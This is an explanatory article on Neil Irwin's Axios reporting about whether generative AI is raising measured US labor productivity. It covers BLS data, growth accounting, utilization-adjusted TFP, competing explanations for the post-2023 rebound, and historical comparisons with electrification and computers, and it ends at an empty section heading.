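# Neil Irwin on whether generative AI is showing up in productivity statistics

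## Irwin's reporting and what productivity statistics measure

Neil Irwin is the chief economic correspondent of Axios, a US digital news company, and the lead author of Axios Macro, its daily newsletter on the economy, according to the Economic Strategy Group's *Neil Irwin* biography. The Cato Institute's *Neil Irwin* profile says he spent 13 years at the Washington Post and was then senior economic correspondent of the New York Times from 2014 to 2021. Ahmed (2021), in *Axios hires Irwin as chief economics correspondent*, reported his move to Axios in December 2021. He had by then been writing about weak growth for years. Irwin (2016), in *We’re in a Low-Growth World. How Did We Get Here?*, wrote that growth in advanced nations had been weaker for longer than at any time in most living people's lives.

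Since 2023 he has used successive data releases to examine whether generative AI, software that writes text or code on request, is raising US economic output per hour worked. In *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth*, Rubinton and Patro (2026) estimate that 55% of people and 37% of workers in the United States were using it in August 2025. That use does not necessarily produce a visible change in the national statistics, but even a small change in productivity growth has a large effect over time. At 1.1% a year, which Axios gives as the average for the 2010s, output per hour doubles in about 63 years, compared with about 30 years at 2.3%.

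The newsletter publishes short news analyses. The July 28 edition of Axios Macro had two items on AI and the economy and totaled 1,071 words (Axios, 2026). The items are written as "we", and some also run as separate articles on the Axios site, so the work is partly collective. Axios' *The two risks from the 2025 productivity boom*, from January 2026, is typical. It opens with a new government figure, a 4.9% rise in productivity, then quotes Jerome Powell, the Federal Reserve chair at the time, and two economists at the research firm SGH Macro on possible causes. AI "might be part of the story", but the surge began in the spring of 2023, when few businesses were using ChatGPT. The article ends with the caution that there is no guarantee the boom will help the job market soon.

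### Output per hour

Labor productivity is inflation-adjusted output divided by hours worked. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes the figure, counts the hours of employees, proprietors and unpaid family workers. Its headline series covers nonfarm businesses, which produced about 76% of GDP in 2025. The series excludes farms, general government, nonprofit institutions and households.

The 4.9% came from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) release of January 8. In the third quarter of 2025, output rose at a 5.4% annualized rate and hours worked at 0.5%. With changes this small, growth in output per hour is approximately the difference between the two rates, or 4.9%.

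An annualized rate expresses a quarter's change as if it continued for a full year. American businesses produced about 1.2% more per hour of work in the summer than in the spring, and four such quarters in a row would compound to the annualized rate of 4.9%. Compared with the same quarter a year earlier, output per hour was up 1.9%. The Axios article qualified its headline figure with a two-year rate of 2.3% but omitted the year-over-year figure.

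### Why the quarterly figures jump around

In April 2024, Axios' *How tight labor markets fuel the productivity surge* called productivity "the dark matter of economics" and described it as a residual whose measurements are "volatile and imprecise". "Residual" is a little loose, since economists usually reserve it for total factor productivity, but it does convey that nobody observes productivity directly. The bureau calculates it from data that other programs and agencies collect for their own purposes.

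Output comes from the GDP accounts, and hours come mostly from a monthly survey of employers, which records hours paid. The bureau subtracts paid time off, adds an estimate of off-the-clock work, and takes the hours of the self-employed from a separate survey of households. An error in any of these figures causes an error in the ratio, which annualizing multiplies by about four. If the first estimate of a quarter's output is 0.25 percent too high, the annualized growth rate will be about one percentage point too high. If the next quarter's estimate is correct, its growth rate will be about one point too low.

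Some of the movement is real but unrelated to technology. The bureau lists the level of output, the use of capacity and the effort of the workforce among the influences on output per hour. For example, a firm whose sales jump will often manage for a few months with its existing staff.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) release of March 5 gave these annualized rates for 2025:

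| Quarter | Output | Hours worked | Labor productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −0.9% | 0.0% | −0.9% |
| Second | 5.2% | 1.0% | 4.2% |
| Third | 5.4% | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| Fourth | 2.6% | −0.2% | 2.8% |

Average productivity for the year rose 2.2%, but quarterly figures varied so much that a reader would have concluded from the first quarter alone that AI had failed to raise productivity, and from the third that it was doing so.

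The third-quarter figure in the table is 5.2%, while Axios had correctly reported 4.9% two months earlier. The figure rose because the bureau's annual correction of the payroll data lowered growth in hours by 0.3 percentage point, while output was unchanged. The bureau later cut its fourth-quarter estimate from 2.8% to 1.8%, as Used Car News reported in *Productivity Increased in Q4*, because output had grown by 1.5% rather than 2.6%.

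Longer averages are steadier, because many errors only shift output from one quarter to its neighbor. In the January release the bureau lowered growth in the first quarter of 2024 by 1.1 points and raised growth in the second by 0.9. All the revisions in that release together raised the average rate for late 2019 to mid-2025 only from 1.8% to 1.9%. The same caution applies to the newest data. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported the annualized quarterly rate, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reported the smaller gain over four quarters.

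Averaging does not help with the harder problem of measuring output. Sytsma (2025), in *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth*, a primer from the research organization RAND, notes that statisticians who miss an improvement in quality will overstate inflation and so understate real output. Output is much harder to count at a hospital or law firm than at a car factory, and free chatbots barely enter GDP. Three economists at the Federal Reserve Board, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), add in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* that statisticians often infer the output of services from revenue, so falling prices can distort the estimates. If AI helps law firms draft contracts faster and they pass the savings on to clients, part of the gain could be missing from the figures.

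### Taking productivity growth apart

Output per hour can rise because workers have more equipment, because they are more skilled, or because the same equipment and skills yield more. Economists separate these with a method called growth accounting. It begins with the growth of output:

$$\Delta \ln Y = \Delta \ln TFP + \alpha\,\Delta \ln K + (1-\alpha)(\Delta \ln H + \Delta \ln LQ)$$

Here Y is output, K is capital, H is hours worked and LQ is labor quality, meaning the skill and experience of the workforce. The symbol Δln stands for a growth rate, near enough. The weight α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital; the rest goes to workers. Income shares serve as weights because, in competitive markets, what an input earns roughly matches what it adds to output. Subtracting the growth of hours from both sides gives the decomposition that Sytsma uses:

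$$\Delta \ln (Y/H) = \Delta \ln TFP + \alpha(\Delta \ln K - \Delta \ln H) + (1-\alpha)\,\Delta \ln LQ$$

Labor productivity growth is approximately the sum of growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the contribution of workforce skills, and capital deepening, which is capital's share of income times growth in capital per hour worked. If capital earns 40% of income and capital per hour worked grows by 2%, capital deepening adds 0.8 percentage points to labor productivity growth.

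TFP is the residual left after economists measure everything else in the equation. They treat it as the best available proxy for technology and better organization, but it also includes every measurement error in the other terms.

The San Francisco Fed publishes such a breakdown for the business sector each quarter on its *Total Factor Productivity* page. For the third quarter of 2025, it shows labor productivity growing at a 4.55% annualized rate, a little below the bureau's figure. Capital deepening and skills together account for 1.03 points of that growth, and TFP accounts for the other 3.52, which on its face suggests rapid technical progress.

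Changes in utilization can distort TFP because the capital term counts machines without accounting for how many hours they run. Suppose a bakery, in an economy where capital earns 40% of income, runs its ovens 10% longer, pays for 10% more hours of work, and bakes 10% more bread. Output per hour has not changed. But the bakery now has fewer ovens per hour worked, so capital deepening contributes minus 4 percentage points, and TFP must contribute plus 4 for the sum to be zero, even though nobody has become better at baking. A data center can produce an even larger effect. If customers keep its servers busy for 10% more of the day and the same technicians look after them, both labor productivity and unadjusted TFP rise by 10%.

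*A Quarterly, Utilization-Adjusted Series on Total Factor Productivity* (Fernald, 2014) describes the dataset behind the San Francisco Fed's page. The dataset estimates changes in utilization, meaning the working week of capital and the effort of labor, and removes them from TFP growth. For the third quarter of 2025, the adjustment removes 1.16 points and leaves TFP growth of 2.35%. For the first quarter of 2026, it turns a rise of 0.18% into a fall of 2.13%. American firms' technology is unlikely to have worsened that quickly, and the quarterly series also omits corrections for imperfect competition and the movement of resources between firms. The adjusted figures are a better guide to technology than the raw ones, but they are still unreliable for a single quarter.

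### Buying AI and using it

AI can affect these statistics in two ways. When a company builds a data center or buys software, that investment counts in GDP immediately. When AI helps a company's staff get more done in the same time, output per hour rises, regardless of when that happens or who made the equipment. Rubinton and Patro make the same distinction, saying that AI already affects GDP through the investment boom, while economists still debate how it will affect productivity.

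The lead item in the July 28 edition of Axios Macro was about spending on AI. The economy grew at a 2.1% annualized rate in the first quarter of 2026, and Axios, citing work by Soto and colleagues, reported that AI spending contributed about 0.73 percentage point of that growth. Net imports of computers and parts subtracted 0.45 point.

Imports are subtracted in calculating GDP because GDP measures what a country produces. When an American firm buys a $30,000 server from abroad, investment and imports each rise by $30,000, and GDP doesn't change. The standalone version, Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026), takes its title from this offset and suggests that AI may play a bigger role in the economy than the headline statistics indicate. That is a fair description of how much companies are spending but a less fair one of American production, since the subtraction only removes a server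 that the investment figure had included.

The 0.73 figure probably already includes the 0.45-point drag from imports, so subtracting 0.45 would count the drag twice. Soto and colleagues built their series to be net of imports, and Axios wrote that the contribution would have been larger without the import drag. On that reading, AI spending contributed about 1.18 points before imports and 0.73 after them. The figures for the last quarter of 2025 follow the same pattern, with a contribution of 0.75 point before imports and 0.14 after a drag of 0.61.

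These figures are all rough. The national accounts have no separate category for AI, so the three economists added up the figures for software, data centers, power facilities and computers. That total includes ordinary office machines and electrical work for other industries, and it leaves out communications equipment, some of which goes into data centers. They also had to scale down the trade figures to allow for computers that consumers bought.

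Better figures still would not show that AI makes workers more productive. The 0.73 figure measures purchases and would be the same even if every new server sat idle. The 0.45 figure mostly reflects where the factories are. Neither accounts for hours worked, and building a data center takes many hours of work.

Once the servers are running, growth accounting counts them as capital and credits their share to capital deepening, whether or not they are useful. If they are useless, output doesn't rise, and TFP falls by the amount credited to capital deepening. The test is still whether output per hour rises, which cannot be determined from investment totals, as Soto and colleagues acknowledge.

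Gains from using AI are also hard to assign to a single category. A lawyer who drafts in three hours what used to take four has raised output per hour by a third, but the investment data may show only a software subscription. Sytsma suggests that AI could appear as higher labor quality if it brings novices closer to the level of veterans. That seems doubtful for the San Francisco Fed's series, which adjusts for the composition of the workforce. A novice who uses a chatbot would still be counted as a novice, so the gain would more likely appear in TFP. Soto and colleagues warn that statisticians may misattribute such gains between TFP and capital deepening.

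According to the San Francisco Fed, labor productivity in the business sector grew at an annualized rate of 0.08% in the first quarter of 2026. AI spending added 0.73 percentage points to GDP growth in the same quarter.

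## The productivity rebound and how much of it AI explains

The rebound began in the spring of 2023. That fall, Axios' *U.S. economy is showing some productivity pep* reported that labor productivity had grown at a 4.7% annualized rate in the third quarter, the fastest outside a recession since 2003, after 3.6% in the second. On February 1, 2024, Axios reported 3.2% growth for the fourth quarter, the third quarter in a row above 3%. Growth for all of 2023 was only 2.0%, which implies a weak start to the year. In January 2026, Axios reported growth of 2.3% a year over two years, about twice the average of the 2010s.

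The March 2026 release from the Bureau of Labor Statistics gives these annual averages for nonfarm businesses:

| Year | Output | Hours worked | Labor productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 7.6% | 5.4% | 2.1% |
| 2022 | 2.5% | 4.0% | −1.5% |
| 2023 | 3.1% | 1.1% | 2.0% |
| 2024 | 2.9% | 0.0% | 3.0% |
| 2025 | 2.6% | 0.4% | 2.2% |

Output grew at about the same pace in each of the last four years, but growth in hours worked fell from 4.0% to almost nothing. That slowdown accounts for about nine-tenths of the swing in productivity growth between 2022 and 2024. Explaining the rebound therefore requires explaining how businesses kept expanding after they nearly stopped adding hours.

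The size of the rebound depends on the baseline. Axios used average growth of 1.1% a year for the 2010s, while the bureau's average from late 2007 to late 2019 is 1.5%. Chad Syverson, a productivity specialist at the University of Chicago, also uses 1.5% for the 2010s in *Understanding AI and Productivity* (2026), an essay for the Economic Innovation Group. He puts growth since mid-2022 at about 2.2%, an acceleration of 0.7 percentage point, compared with 1.2 points in the Axios figures. Even 0.7 point would leave GDP per person 7% higher after a decade. But 2.2% is also the bureau's average since 1947, so the recent pace is unusual only compared with the years just before it.

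Revisions have mostly strengthened the case for a rebound. The bureau's March 2026 correction to the payroll data lowered hours in every quarter from spring 2024 to summer 2025 and raised productivity growth for 2024 from 2.8% to 3.0%. In September, Newsroom America reported productivity growth of 1.4% for the second quarter of 2026. By November the figure was 2.1%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *U.S. Nonfarm Productivity Jumped 3.6%, Well Above Forecasts* (2026), which put the consensus forecast for the third quarter at 2.8%.

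Although productivity grew 3.6% that quarter, growth over four quarters had slowed to 2.1%. It had been 2.9% in the year to the first quarter, according to GSFM's investor note *Nonfarm Labor Productivity Growth*. The annual rate fell because the very strong spring and summer of 2025 dropped out of the comparison.

### Explanations that do not need AI

Powell first attributed the rebound to the pandemic. At a press conference on January 31, 2024, he said that the economy was still getting through the aftermath and guessed that productivity growth would "be back where we were". Axios noted that the repair of supply chains and the return of people to the workforce had lifted productivity temporarily, and that neither could continue forever. Whether the rebound would last mattered for interest rates, because rapid productivity growth had let inflation fall without a slowdown. Powell also doubted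 that generative AI would help soon, saying "probably not in the short run". Axios observed that Fed officials have no special insight into the effects of new technology.

If Powell's guess had been right, growth would have faded once the recovery was complete, but it rose to 3.0% in 2024. A recovery should also only return output per hour to its old path. Growth of 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle, has left output per hour about 4% higher than it would have been at the old rate. Syverson thinks the rise and fall of productivity during the pandemic was mostly a measurement effect, caused by changes in who was working and how intensively firms used their resources. When restaurants closed in 2020, for example, many hours of low measured output dropped out of the average, and they returned when the restaurants reopened. Recovery may explain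 some of the growth in 2023, but it doesn't explain the next two years well.

A second explanation is the shortage of workers. Deutsche Bank economists quoted by Axios in 2023 argued that expensive labor encourages firms to replace people with equipment and to use what they have more efficiently. Rich Lesser, global chair of Boston Consulting Group, told Axios in April 2024 that wages were still rising by 3% or 4% while companies had lost much of their power to raise prices, so they had to find savings. He had met an executive of a California restaurant chain who planned to respond to a $20 minimum wage with fewer staff and more checkout kiosks.

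On this account, productivity should grow fastest when workers are scarce, and the pressure to raise it should ease when hiring slows. Hiring slowed sharply in 2025 and productivity growth fell from 3.0% to 2.2%, which fits the theory modestly well, though growth was still well above the rates of the 2010s. By January 2026 Axios had added a delay to the theory, saying that firms bought labor-saving tools when workers were scarce and that those tools were now raising productivity. Powell had suggested in December 2025 that the pandemic may have led businesses to automate more, which would be a lasting gain. A delay would explain why growth stayed high after hiring slowed, but it also makes the theory harder to test, since nobody knows how long such investments take to raise productivity.

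Tim Duy and Josh Lehner of SGH Macro proposed the "tenure dividend". Few people were being hired in 2025 and few were quitting, so the average worker had been in the job longer and knew it better. The RAND primer confirms that a shift toward more experienced workers raises measured productivity even if nothing else changes. The gain would shrink or reverse when hiring revived and new people needed training.

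This plausibly contributed to productivity growth in 2025 but probably didn't start the rebound. Syverson notes that the acceleration coincided with unusually high job switching and business formation as the pandemic ended, the opposite of the conditions Duy and Lehner describe. The two ideas are compatible if workers first moved to jobs that suited them better and then stayed long enough to become good at them.

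Axios also considered business investment, including a boost from the Trump administration's tax and deregulatory policies, but pointed out that the 2024 election was still far off in the spring of 2023. Investment of any kind should appear as capital deepening. In the San Francisco Fed's breakdown for the third quarter of 2025, capital deepening and workforce skills together accounted for less than 25% of productivity growth. Neither new equipment nor the measured experience of the workforce was therefore probably the main cause in that quarter, though a single quarter is weak evidence.

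Other coverage of the same release gave AI more prominence. The Standard's *US third quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years* opened by linking the 4.9% rise to heavy investment in AI. According to GSFM, such spending might raise productivity even if AI helped hardly anyone work faster, because it adds to output while requiring little labor. That can be true of software or power equipment made in the United States, but not of imported servers.

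### Timing

A rebound that began in the spring of 2023 is as hard to attribute to AI as to the tax policies. Syverson's dating makes AI even harder to credit, because he puts the start of the acceleration in mid-2022, several months before ChatGPT's release. Spending on AI was then still small relative to the economy. He concludes that the timing "leans against AI being the sole initial cause".

Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), four economists on the staff of the Federal Reserve Board, reach a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. They find that AI's effects on aggregate productivity growth appear small so far, and that the recent pickup probably reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI. They still expect AI to have large and persistent effects on productivity, and think growth may rise further over the next several years as firms learn to use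 it. Most of their analysis dates from June 2026, before the strong third quarter, and the views are their own, not the Fed's.

*AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* quotes the economist Daniel Rock, who thinks the AI now showing up in the statistics is probably the machine learning of the 2010s, such as systems that make predictions from large sets of data. Businesses had that technology well before 2022, so his explanation avoids the timing problem. But he also thinks generative AI, the technology at issue in Axios's coverage, is still too young to show up in the statistics.

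### Industries

Industries that use AI heavily have pulled ahead in productivity, as expected if AI is raising it, but their lead began before the pandemic, when high-quality language models were not yet in wide use. These findings come from an analysis by Ernie Tedeschi, chief economist at the payments company Stripe, which Axios covered in July 2026 in *Productivity is booming — but AI may not be the reason*. Information and finance companies may adopt AI early for the same reasons they adopted earlier software early, so a simple comparison of growth rates could overstate AI's effect by including an advantage these companies already had.

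Syverson deals with that problem by looking at changes. For each sector, he subtracts its contribution to national productivity growth in 2007–19 from its contribution in 2019–25, so any advantage the sector has always had cancels out. A sector's contribution is its productivity growth multiplied by its share of all hours worked. If a sector with 10% of hours keeps that share and its productivity growth rises by one percentage point, its contribution rises by about 0.1 points. The same improvement in a sector with 2% of hours adds about 0.02 points. He then compares these changes with the share of firms using AI in a 2025 Census Bureau survey, weighted by employment.

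Sectors with more AI use had a larger pickup in productivity growth, but with so few sectors, the correlation is too weak to rule out chance. The main reason is retail, where productivity accelerated sharply despite low use of AI. Without retail, the correlation is more than twice as large and much less likely to be due to chance. Syverson is right to warn against simply dropping retail, because it is evidence that something other than AI can produce a large acceleration. Self-checkout machines and a shortage of shop workers are plausible causes.

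ChatGPT did not exist for the first half of 2019–25, so even a strong correlation over that period could reflect the shift to remote work or online sales during the pandemic. Tedeschi's and Syverson's results are therefore consistent with each other. Industries that use a lot of AI were already growing faster and may have gained a little more since, but the data cannot yet separate that gain from chance or the pandemic.

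Stephen Brown of Capital Economics is more confident about the evidence from information and communication technology. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) quotes a February 2026 note in which he observed that the sector's output rose in the third quarter of 2025 while its employment fell. He attributed earlier job cuts to overhiring in the pandemic but saw AI as a factor in the later ones. These industries use AI, especially for programming, but they also sell it, and a cloud company can meet a surge in orders by running more servers with the same staff.

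### Total factor productivity

Tedeschi found that output per hour had risen 2.5% over the previous year, compared with 1.6% a year over the past two decades, while TFP was little changed. His most important claim is that the difference came from heavier use of existing capital: longer factory runs, busier servers and fuller hotels.

The argument depends on whether Tedeschi's TFP figure is adjusted for utilization, which Axios does not specify. For example, if labor productivity grows by 2.5% and capital deepening and skills contribute 1.0 point, unadjusted TFP grows by 1.5%. If heavier use of buildings and machines accounts for 1.2 points of that, adjusted TFP grows by only 0.3%, and Tedeschi's description fits. But if the unadjusted figure has barely moved, new capital or better skills must account for nearly all the growth in labor productivity. Heavier use could then have contributed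 only if technology or efficiency had deteriorated by about as much.

So the claim makes most sense with adjusted TFP. The article obscures this by using "capital intensity" and "utilization" as names for the same thing. Economists normally use capital intensity to mean the amount of capital per worker or per hour, which rises when a bakery buys a second oven, but not when it runs the first one for longer.

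The San Francisco Fed's adjusted series supports this reading. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, reports that the measure grew just 0.2% year on year, which he considers hardly suggestive of "something big". He calls it labor productivity, but the description matches adjusted TFP. GSFM cites the same series as evidence that underlying efficiency has been slowing. Both sources rely on one dataset and its estimate of utilization, which is hard to measure, so they are not independent confirmations.

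Syverson says in a footnote that the pattern in labor productivity also holds for TFP, which appears to contradict Tedeschi. He doesn't mention adjusting for utilization. If he used unadjusted TFP, both could be right, since heavier use of capital could have made it grow faster. They also cover different periods, as Syverson was describing the years since 2022 and Tedeschi mainly the latest year.

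The utilization story has two weaknesses. First, factories are a poor example for the early part of the rebound, because manufacturing output fell by 0.4% in 2023 and 0.9% in 2024, according to the bureau's March release, before rising by 1.1% in 2025. Second, busier servers are partly an effect of AI. If customers use chatbots more, measured productivity rises in the industry that sells AI, but that is little evidence of whether the customers are getting more done.

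Flat total factor productivity would not entirely rule out a contribution from AI. Fortune (2026) describes AI tools as a form of capital deepening, and some of their benefit would be counted under capital deepening if the statistics record them as capital. Tedeschi told Axios that AI is "part of the story" of a period of high productivity growth, but that its role matters for judging how long the growth will last. In Stripe's *Economists on AI*, he called the 2.2% growth of 2025 solid but "not exactly gangbusters", compared with 4% in 1999.

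### Brynjolfsson's case for AI

Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, made the most prominent argument on the other side in the Financial Times in February 2026. He noted that the Bureau of Labor Statistics had cut its estimate of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, compared with 1.46 million in 2024. Forecasters still expected GDP growth of 3.7% for the fourth quarter. The same output from fewer workers means higher productivity, and Brynjolfsson calculated that productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the 1.4% average of the past decade. He took this as a sign that businesses were moving from investing in AI to benefiting from it, as his J-curve theory predicts.

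The official figures that followed were close to his number on one measure and well below it on another. In March the bureau put productivity growth at 2.8% from the fourth quarter of 2024 to the fourth quarter of 2025, but at 2.2% when it compared the two years' averages. The final quarter was weaker than forecasters had expected, and the bureau later cut its productivity estimate for that quarter, which lowers the first measure to about 2.5%. On annual averages, productivity grew more slowly in 2025 than in 2024, which counts against the idea that 2025 was the year of takeoff.

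A larger problem is that the payroll revision shows only that productivity grew faster, not why. Fewer jobs with the same output is as consistent with Duy and Lehner's tenure dividend, or with pandemic-era automation, as it is with AI. To connect the figure with AI, Brynjolfsson relied on a small group of "power users" who have automated whole streams of work with AI agents and finish in hours what used to take weeks. He acknowledged that many businesses still use AI in minimal ways. A small group probably could not have moved the national average much unless their gains were enormous.

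Economists disagreed about the new data. Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo wrote that weekend that AI was "everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data", and found no sign of it in the profit margins of large companies outside the biggest technology firms. Imas had previously thought that the gains in workplace studies were not yet visible in national statistics, but after the upward revision he concluded in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* (2026) that they were beginning to appear.

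Brynjolfsson said that confirming the trend would take several more periods of sustained growth. Productivity growth of 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026 is above his 1.4% baseline but below 2.7%. That is consistent with a lasting improvement, though it would disappoint anyone who expected growth to accelerate.

### How AI could sustain a rebound it did not start

Most of the other explanations describe gains that happen once. A restaurant can replace its cashiers with kiosks only once, and a full hotel has no more rooms to fill. Even if nobody changed jobs for a year, the average worker would gain at most one year of experience. Each of these changes raises the level of output per hour, but growth then slows again unless there is another source of gains.

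AI could be making up for the one-time gains as they fade. Suppose that the old trend is 1.5% and that one-time gains added 0.7 point to growth in 2024 but add only 0.1 point in 2027. If AI's contribution rises from nothing to 0.6 point over the same period, total growth is 2.2% in both years. The headline figure would be the same even though AI had replaced nearly all of the one-time gains. Evidence about 2023 cannot rule this out, because it concerns only how the rebound started.

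Syverson argues on similar grounds that AI becomes a more plausible driver the longer the acceleration lasts. A longer acceleration does make one-time gains a less likely explanation. But productivity growth of about 2.2% is the average for American businesses since 1947, including long periods with almost no AI, so its persistence could also mean that the slow 2010s were the exception.

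## The comparison with electricity and computers

Irwin attended the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024, where executives were predicting that companies would soon move from AI experiments to everyday use. He asked in Axios Macro whether 2024 would be "more like 1987 or more like 1995". In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics", and economists now call that gap the Solow paradox. Productivity growth sped up from about 1995, helped by information technology, and wages rose while inflation stayed low.

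Irwin expected AI to bring significant change in 2024 but was not certain it would show up in the statistics. Productivity grew quickly that year, but economists still disagree about whether AI contributed much.

### Electric motors

The best-known explanation for such delays comes from Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, who in 1990 compared the computer with the dynamo, a machine that generates electric current. Pethokoukis (2023), in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*, quotes David's remark that an observer in 1900 was as far from Edison's first power stations as David's readers were from the first microprocessor. In 1900, about two decades after those stations opened, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery. They did not pass 50% until about 1920.

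*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine 1983) describes how factories switched from steam to electric power. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned iron shafts along the ceiling of every floor, and leather belts connected the machines to the shafts. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop the whole building. At first, owners replaced the engine with an electric motor and kept everything else. In a Connecticut textile mill, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. The mill could now draw power from a dam upriver, but work on the factory floor didn't change.

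Later, owners gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. Eventually they put a motor on every machine, which was called unit drive. Machines no longer had to stand in rows under a shaft, so owners could arrange them in the order of the work. In *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, David and Wright (2003) describe how owners saved by building lighter, single-story factories, moving materials through them faster, and changing one department without stopping the others.

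All this took about 40 years, largely because the old plants still worked and it did not pay to scrap them. Architects and engineers also had to learn how to design electric factories for many different industries, and power from utilities became much cheaper only after about 1914. The eventual gains were large. By Devine's figures, output per hour in manufacturing rose 28% in the two decades to 1919 and 72% in the decade to 1929.

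Electricity was not the only cause. David and Wright point out that mass immigration from Europe had ended, and that industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Expensive labor gave firms a reason to reorganize, as the shortage of workers after the pandemic may have done. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) better isolates the effect of electricity by comparing manufacturers within North Carolina. It finds that those that electrified between 1905 and 1926 raised their productivity relative to those that did not.

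### Computers

Solow could not see computers in the statistics partly because businesses did not yet have many of them. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology’s Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, cites estimates that computers provided 0.56% of the services of all business equipment in 1979, 4.9% in 1985 and 13.8% in 1990. He reckoned that computers had spread about as far through the economy by the late 1980s as electrification had through American factories at the start of the 20th century.

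Offices used their first personal computers much as factories had used their first motors. Many companies added them to an existing mainframe and used them as little more than terminals. Writing a business letter involved file servers, software support and decisions about formatting, which could use up the time saved on typing. David thought the larger gains would come when firms redesigned work around networks, for example by handling orders, invoices and payments electronically. In 2000 he described much of this as still to come.

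The statistics also had to improve. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, note that about 13 years passed between Solow's remark and a consensus that information technology was contributing significantly to growth. They work at the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles GDP. In 1996 the bureau adopted output measures that better captured the shift toward computers, and in 1999 it began to count software as investment. Before then, it treated a company's software purchases as a cost of producing something else, like an electricity bill. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also made more use of price indexes that adjust for improvements in computer quality.

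The consensus that emerged only partly fits David's account. According to Highfill and Samuels, the production of information technology was the main source of TFP growth in the mid-1990s and early 2000s. Businesses that bought computers gained from having more equipment, but economists found little evidence of wider benefits. So the surge came largely from chip and computer makers becoming more productive, and perhaps less from offices reorganizing. If AI follows the same course, the first clear gains could appear among the companies that supply it, well before hospitals or law firms see much difference.

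### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) models this delay. A firm that adopts a general-purpose technology must also design new processes, train its workers and adapt its software. This work takes paid hours and creates lasting value, much of which the national accounts miss. Measured productivity is therefore too low while firms are investing, and later grows faster than actual productivity as the investment starts to pay off.

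Suppose a firm sells $20 million of goods a year. For one year, its staff spend 5% of their time reorganizing the firm around AI, which reduces sales by $1 million. The following year everyone returns to normal work, and the new processes raise sales to $21 million. Prices and total hours do not change.

| | Before | Reorganization | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | $20m | $19m | $21m |
| Unmeasured investment | $0 | $1m | $0 |
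| Measured growth in output per hour | – | −5% | 10.5% |
| Growth with the investment included | – | 0% | 5% |

Both methods give growth of 5% over the two years, but the official figures show a slump and a boom when the firm actually had one flat year and one good one. They would also count the whole gain as TFP growth, although part of it is a return on the $1 million of reorganization.

To estimate hidden investment across the economy, Brynjolfsson and colleagues use stock market values. If investors value a company at far more than its buildings and equipment are worth, the difference may reflect skills and processes that do not appear on its balance sheet. They calculate that TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official measure, with software making a particularly large contribution. The effects of AI were still small but growing. The method assumes that market prices are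 right, so during a boom it could count investors' excessive optimism about AI as hidden investment.

The J-curve is also hard to test against recent national data. The rebound came just as firms began to adopt generative AI, so any initial dip must have been smaller than the other forces pushing growth up. The data are consistent with either a hidden dip or no dip at all.

### How much reorganization AI needs

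In July 2023, Axios' *What AI means for growth, incomes and inflation* reported Brynjolfsson's view that generative AI had reached a stage closer to 1995 than to 1987, since people were already using it to change how they did business. He expected it to take off faster than computers had because there was "not as much complementary investment that is required". According to Irwin's Davos dispatch, most knowledge workers already sit at a computer all day, so their employers do not need to buy much new equipment.

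But equipment was only part of what delayed the earlier technologies. Irwin countered that companies must check new software for security and accuracy, retrain their employees and rework their processes, which usually takes time. He added that these changes might even slow productivity growth during the changeover, which is the dip in the J-curve.

The tools have spread quickly. Baily, Byrne and colleagues, in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, cite a Gallup survey from late 2025 in which 50% of American workers had used AI at work. But only 13% used it daily, and a Census Bureau survey found that about 17% of firms were using it in March 2026. In all four of their sector case studies, companies were experimenting with generative AI to cut costs but often faced regulation, skill shortages and high adoption costs.

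Companies have been much slower to reorganize around AI than to buy it. In *AI's anti-change agents*, a November article for Axios, Peck (2026) describes a dinner where human resources executives discussed the problem. One had inherited a $10 million AI bill with no clear explanation of what the company had gained. Others thought entire workflows might need to be redesigned. Banks were holding back for fear of hacks, or of being liable when an AI agent bought something a customer didn't want. Brian Elliott, of the workplace consulting firm Charter, told Peck that individuals report gains but companies see hardly any results. He said AI has sped up writing code but not deciding what to do with it.

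Several of Peck's sources sell advice on reorganizing companies, so they have an interest in finding that companies need it. The Atlanta Fed has no such interest, and its survey of about 750 executives points to a similar conclusion. *Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn't more efficient* (Bove, 2026) reports that the executives believed AI had raised productivity by more than researchers could find in measures such as revenue. The Atlanta Fed attributed the difference to a delay before the gains reach output. Executives may also overestimate their gains.

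Software engineering is the main exception. Peck writes that there is little question AI has changed how programmers work, and software companies can test and distribute a new product without rebuilding anything physical. Outside software, Irwin's caution has held up better than Brynjolfsson's timetable. Brynjolfsson was right that firms would need little new equipment of their own, but they have been slow to decide who does what and who is responsible when the software makes a mistake.

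### 1999 and 2002

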